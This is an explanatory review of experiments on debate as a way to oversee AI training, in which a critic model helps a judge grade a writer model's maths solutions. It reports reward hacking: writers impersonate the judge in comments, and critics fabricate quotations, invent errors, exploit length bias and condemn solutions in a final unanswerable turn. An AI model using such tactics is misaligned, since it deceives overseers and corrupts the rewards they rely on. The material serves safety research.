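where *t* and *f* are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, *a* is the share of solutions that are right and *p* the share that the judge accepts. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In the earlier 100-answer example, the judge's MCC falls from 0.62 to 0.26 as its false-positive rate rises from 30% to 70%. In the runs without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. With one, it stayed stable for much longer, so the reward continued to favour right answers.

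Without a critic, the writer learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the writer didn't develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, since it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

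Further runs used only a fifth of the training problems. This reduced rewards on new problems much more when training used true labels than when it used the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for fooling the judge work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn to hack from a few vulnerable prompts and then do it everywhere.

### A weaker judge and another round

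Debate matters most when the judge can't work out the answer itself. To create this situation, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the writer hacked this weakened judge faster than the standard one. A critique helped, and letting the writer reply helped more. With the reply, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge with a critique alone. The reply made no difference with the standard judge, which was already performing well.

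The debates behind this improvement were often bad. When the writer could not reply, the critic mostly made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the writer had misread the problem, and the judge readily accepted these claims. When the writer could reply, it used bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The judge then paid more attention to the mathematics, but Kenton and colleagues say that neither player learned the behaviour they had hoped for.

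The researchers also told the writer to answer wrongly and, in some runs with the weakened judge, told the critic to mislead. The writer soon stopped following its instructions and became about as accurate as in ordinary runs, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Training didn't stop the critic from inventing errors. The researchers note that instructing a model to deceive is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change.

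### When the critic hacks the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The critic was exploiting the judge's bias toward longer text. Norman and colleagues had measured practically no preference for length in 21 judges, but they tested ordinary pairs of answers, which nobody had optimised to exploit such a preference. Kenton and colleagues now expect the critic to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players.

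Limiting critics to 150 words or fewer prevented this, though critics allowed the full 150 were more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A short limit may not leave a critic room to explain a subtle error. A critic can explain an arithmetic slip in 50 words but may need more to explain a flaw in the design of a clinical trial.

A writer can still learn from debates with a dishonest critic because, as with GRPO, its training depends on how much more reward a right solution gets than a wrong one. Suppose a judge alone accepts 95% of right solutions and 85% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these rates to 50% and 20%. The judge now rejects half of the right solutions, but the gap between the two rates has grown from 10 percentage points to 30. If the critic wins nearly every time, as it did without word limits, both rates approach zero and the writer has almost nothing to learn from.

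This may explain a result by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to debate mathematics problems. The writer's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to fool the judge with harsh, baseless objections, which led the judge to reject more and more correct solutions. In debates with two turns each, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then condemn it in the last turn, when the writer could no longer reply.

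Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their results partly to the tasks. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its output to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' policy still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising. No one has directly tested either explanation, and the two experiments also used different models, judges and prompts.

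### How much the critic has to learn

Two other studies from 2026 examined critics without training them. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, selected among many sampled answers and critiques as a substitute for training, which takes more compute. Elasky and colleagues only measured whether a critique helped the judge. These differences affect what each study can establish.

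| Study | How the players improve | Tasks | When the critic does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, both roles | Hard mathematics | The judge rejects the solution |
| Wells and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, both roles | Easier mathematics | The judge rejects the solution |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among fixed samples | Programs, visual puzzles, Lean proofs | The judge rejects the solution |
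| Elasky and colleagues | They don't | Programs, visual puzzles | It judges the solution correctly |

Gould and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model gave every pair a score. In the ideal case, this selects the solution

$$\arg\max_a\,\min_c\,J(a,c)$$

where *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's score for solution *a* after it reads critique *c*. If the best critique lowers one solution's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and another's from 0.7 to 0.6, the second solution wins, although the judge alone would have picked the first.

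Without a critic, choosing solutions by the judge's score lowered accuracy on programming problems and Lean proofs. Adding a critic counteracted this, but picking the most damaging critique worked no better than using an ordinary one, within the margin of error. Letting the writer reply helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with proofs.

A fixed critic would be much simpler to use than one in training, but Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics in preliminary runs and found them no better than having no critic. This may be because a policy in training can learn to get past a critic that never changes, whereas selection only chooses among existing solutions. Gould and colleagues note that their method can't detect tricks that a policy learns on one question and applies to others. They also tested only 28 questions in the main experiment, with reasoning turned off, and may not have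 selected strongly enough for a better critic to matter. The full procedure takes more than 52,000 model calls per question, at a cost of about $500.

Elasky and colleagues paired five stronger models with five weaker judges. The critic could agree with the solution, and the baseline was a writer who defended it without opposition. In three pairings, the critic made the judge's verdicts clearly more accurate, mainly because the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The result depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims.

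Without a critic, gpt-oss-20b, one of the judges that didn't benefit, checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise mostly summarised what the players had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the study can't show which matters more. But both are easy to test before training, on problems with known answers. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique. Further exchanges changed few verdicts, but Elasky and colleagues caution that they might still be useful in training.

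The judge may be the bottleneck, since even a critic that knows the right answer has to get the judge to accept it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict.

### From mathematics to open-ended text

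A critic's objection helps only if the judge can tell whether it is sound. In mathematics, even a weak judge can often redo a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on tasks without an objective answer. They say the most critical question left open is whether debate works on such tasks.

Some objections to ordinary text are easy to check. If a reply about ibuprofen doesn't mention the kidneys, a critic can say so, and the judge only has to reread the reply. Such objections should help with judges' most common errors with rubrics, such as giving full credit when a reply meets only half of a criterion. Checking them might even be easier than judging mathematics, where Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A flaw in the reasoning didn't settle that, so the judge might still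 have had to solve the problem.

Other objections depend on facts outside the text. Suppose the reply cites a trial and the critic says that no such trial exists. A judge without access to the medical literature cannot tell who is right, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a real trial. Irving and colleagues make this point with a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden. A developer could let the judge look up sources, but any improvement might then come from the search rather than the debate.

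A critic can nearly always find something to object to in an essay or story. In mathematics, quibbles about wording rarely won the critic a majority of the votes. But a story has no final answer to show that a quibble doesn't matter, and a critic whose reward is 1 − *r* gains from every objection that lowers the score. The writer might then learn to produce cautious stories that offer little to criticise but aren't necessarily good.

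Human judges can also be misled. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 297 people judged written debates that exploited a cognitive bias in favour of one side. The 86 who felt most confident were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the side the bias favoured, although this trend was barely statistically significant. People with experience of debating or judging debates did no better, nor did those who said they knew the bias.

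Researchers have trained debaters on text, but only on reading questions with an answer key. The 2024 experiment improved a judge's accuracy. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models checking the final subclaims. The players either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale, and that training may not reach an equilibrium that rewards honesty in theory. However, their players had only a billion parameters and trained for at most 100 rounds, so the result is weak evidence of how a model like Gemini would do.

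Neither experiment tests whether debate makes a long answer more truthful or a story better, and Elasky and colleagues leave open-ended tasks and rubrics to future work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar oversight method in production.
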